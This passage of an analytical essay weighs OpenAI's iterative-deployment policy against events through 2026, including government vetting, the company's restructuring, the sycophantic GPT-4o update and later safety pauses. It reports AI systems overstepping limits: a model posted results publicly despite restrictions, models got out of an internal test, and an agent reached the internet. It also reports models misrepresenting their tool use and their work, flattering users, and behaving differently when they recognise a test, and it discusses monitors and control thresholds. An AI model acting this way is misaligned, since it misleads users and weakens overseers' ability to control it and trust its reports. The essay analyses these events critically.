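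The United States moved closer to approving AI models as it does drugs, though no law established such a system. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make OpenAI's rival Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

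Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He said this was the fastest way to get a wider release, which he hoped would follow a couple of weeks later. Anthropic had just lost two models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order. In October, a Lawfare analysis called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

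But it lacks much of what makes drug approval useful. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the regulator wants. When OpenAI agreed to the GPT-5.6 preview, it was unclear what the vetting involved or how long it would last. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the review makes models safer or only delays their release.

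The officials worried that models able to find flaws in software might reach adversaries before safeguards were ready. Brockman would presumably agree that this specific harm deserves attention. But the government could act on it in advance only by controlling who got the model, so in practice it had to regulate the means. His prediction about expertise also came only partly true. According to Reuters, the request grew out of talks with the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology, not with agencies across the government.

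### Profit

Segall's challenge about money concerned the motive for early release, since releasing products is also how OpenAI makes money. Brockman replied that OpenAI was "a weird-looking company". Yao reports him saying that the founders had tried hard to raise money as a nonprofit, and that one Silicon Valley investor had called $100 million a staggering amount for a nonprofit to raise. OpenAI raised that amount but decided that it could not raise $1 billion.

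In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money, with two protections that Brockman described on stage. The nonprofit controlled the company, and most of the nonprofit's board members had no financial interest in it. Investors' returns were also capped. OpenAI's 2019 announcement set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Brockman invited the audience to hold OpenAI accountable.

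In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give up much of this. In a post titled *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The group said the change would remove the nonprofit's control, the limit on profits and the legal duty to put the mission first.

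OpenAI retreated on control in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, and completed a revised restructuring that October. Its announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, shows what happened to Brockman's two protections:

- **Control stayed, at least formally.** The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A safety committee under the foundation can still stop a release.
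- **The limit on profits went.** Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares. The foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

Altman argued that the limit had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This argument has some merit. If OpenAI had done well but never reached the limits, the nonprofit might have received very little, whereas 26% of a large company is worth a lot.

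But the limit was meant for the case where OpenAI builds AGI and earns more than any company in history. Under the old rules, once investors had reached their limits, the nonprofit would have received all of the next $100 in profit. Now it gets about $26, or less as OpenAI issues more shares, plus whatever the 15-year clause adds. The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely profitable, in return for a share of more ordinary profits. That seems a strange trade for an organisation whose founders expected AGI to arrive and hoped it would benefit everyone.

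The remaining control may also be weaker than it looks. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. Commercial pressure has also grown far greater since Segall interviewed Brockman. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026, over a thousand times the sum that had once shocked an investor. By June, OpenAI was considering when to go public.

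Brockman's audience in Austin had no real means of taking up his invitation, but the attorneys general did, because state law gives them power over charities. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge only after the attorneys general became involved.

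## Have OpenAI's later releases borne the argument out?

If Brockman was right, public use should reveal faults that testing missed while they are still small enough to fix, and each release should make the next one safer. His assumption that most of the danger starts when a model reaches the public has held up least well.

### The over-flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

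A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had given a thumbs up, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

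The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because the users had liked it. The company later admitted this was the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the flattering version was public for about five days.

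This is close to what Brockman predicted. Public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. The company also realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. OpenAI would have struggled to learn that from private testing.

OpenAI might have caught the update's flattery before launch by listening to its own testers. Brockman had wanted wide use partly because OpenAI needed feedback, but public feedback helped cause this problem by favouring flattery both in training and in the trial before launch. OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and afterwards it concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. This is a problem for a policy of small steps, since a company can't always tell in advance how big a step is.

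### Harm to vulnerable users

OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't undo anything people had done on the new one's advice. It is hard to say how much harm that advice caused. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the updated chatbot encouraged a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. Because the user was pretending, the exchange shows how the model could treat a vulnerable person but is not evidence that it injured one.

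In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed to his death.

If the allegations are true, they weaken Brockman's argument more than the update did. They would mean that ordinary versions of GPT-4o had a dangerous fault for months without public use revealing it. Flattery was easy to notice because millions of people saw it at once and could compare their experiences, whereas a distressed teenager's conversation with the model is private, and nobody else may read it until after the harm is done.

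ChatGPT has so many users that a fault harmless to almost all of them can still reach a very large number of people in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the share was the same in April, roughly 750,000 people a week were having such conversations then. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them.

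### Using old conversations to test new models

The clearest way in which one release can make the next safer is a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It works like this:

1. Researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, strip out identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
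2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each fault is the forecast for the new model.
4. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how good the forecast was.

One advantage is that models find it harder to tell that they are in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort test sessions from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

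The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, and compared the method with two simpler ones. One, "hard prompts", used OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other, "no change", assumed that each fault would be as common in the new model as in the last.

| What the researchers compared | Deployment Simulation's result | Simpler method |
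|---|---|---|
| Whether a fault would become more or less common, if its rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right 92% of the time | Hard prompts: 54% |
| How common each kind of banned content would be in GPT-5.4 | Closer in 6 of 9 categories | Hard prompts |
| How common each fault would be in GPT-5.4 | Better in 11 of 20 categories | No change |
| The same, for faults whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Closer in 8 of 11 categories | No change |

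The 92% figure leaves out faults whose rates barely changed and covers only the categories that the hard prompts also tested. Accuracy across all the tracked categories was lower, at 84%. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change. The method seems to help mainly when a fault's rate changes a lot, which is when a company most needs a warning, but the company can't know beforehand which faults those will be.

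Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce. Tool use remains difficult to simulate because a model that edits files or sends requests changes its environment, and the simulation has to imitate those changes.

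A more basic limit of simulation is that it can miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT had a billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 100 times a week.

Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden, large jump in what models can do. The method therefore relies on the same assumption as Brockman's argument, that each model is fairly similar to the last.

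The study gives some reason to doubt that a company needs to keep releasing models quickly to learn. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old conversations are less useful, but outsiders can still use them to check a company's models.

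### Failures before release

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems before, or without, public release. In July 2026 OpenAI described giving limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one case, OpenAI told it to share some results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them on a public site. The model posted them there, despite restrictions meant to stop it.

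The leak was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't undo it by quickly taking the submission down. Competitors had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries of their own.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

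OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. It does support learning in steps, but calling it iterative deployment stretches the term, because the public played no part. Limited use by staff under close monitoring exposed the failures, which supports widening access slowly as much as releasing early.

The same month, OpenAI models got out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. Iterative deployment is a policy about when to release models, so it can't do much about models that OpenAI doesn't intend to release.

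OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework*, which ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability, in December 2023, nine months after SXSW. Under the framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the highest level, "Critical", also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

The definition of Critical makes the reason fairly clear. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Such a model could do serious damage if it misbehaved in a test or if somebody stole it, so keeping it from customers removes only some of the risk.

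The framework's weak point is competition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line saying OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards as well as hurry its launches.

### The slowdown of August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

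Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The company was also still holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

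According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety, and the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. The pause is therefore decent evidence that the framework can affect what OpenAI does. But the pause was limited. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

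When Astra came out in September, Brockman called it "our most aligned model yet". On 20 September, an AI agent in training gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. In August the company had said that staff should pause work within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they could show that the alarm was false. If this was one of those alerts, the response was far too slow. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, and has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

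During that pause OpenAI cancelled a release. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks unaided. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. The company told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

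OpenAI seems to have learned this from an earlier release. In 2025 it overruled testers who were uneasy about a popular model. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when other results were good, and in 2026 it withheld a more capable model because of deception. That decision also fits badly with Brockman's rule of thumb that a release without failures came too late, because OpenAI had found the failures privately and didn't think it needed the public to find more.

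On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI treats the move to internal deployment as a large increase in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. In 2023 Brockman had described moving in steps from one public model to the next. OpenAI now also takes steps within the development of a single model, most of them before its public release.

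### Brockman in 2026

In his September interview with Stratechery, Brockman argued both for releasing sooner and for going slower. He wanted defenders to make full use of the Defender's Window, and complained that an instinct to "restrict access massively" wastes it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case. Brockman also thought it important that the ability not stay confined to a few labs.

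He may have been thinking of Anthropic, since he had just mentioned its model Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months.

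How much restricted access to Mythos hurt other defenders depends on what the model could do. Defenders need to find software flaws more than they need to exploit them, though a working attack helps show that a flaw is real. If Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws but only a little better at finding them, restricted access may have denied attackers more than it denied defenders. If it was also much better at finding them, the defenders left out lost more. Brockman said that defenders would have made "much less progress" with the weaker models of a few months earlier, which suggests that the lost time wasn't very valuable.

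OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than his complaint implies. OpenAI also gives vetted defenders access to stronger abilities than it gives the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, and that neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

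In 2023 Brockman worried mainly that the public was unprepared for what AI could do. By 2026 he was also arguing for going slower, because safety, security and alignment work inside the labs was becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". Early release helps the public prepare, but a company gains little by releasing a model it can't yet control. Early release and going slower are compatible if OpenAI waits until a model is safe enough and then releases it quickly, but that policy depends almost entirely on how OpenAI judges "safe enough".

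On 30 November he and Altman proposed that labs settle part of that question together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind, and wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

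They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but because it is an average, it can hide a sudden jump in a dangerous skill such as hacking.

The proposal differs considerably from Brockman's position in 2023, when he told Anderson that nobody could choose to have powerful AI arrive much later. He now thinks labs might be able to choose limits if they act together. He and Altman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.
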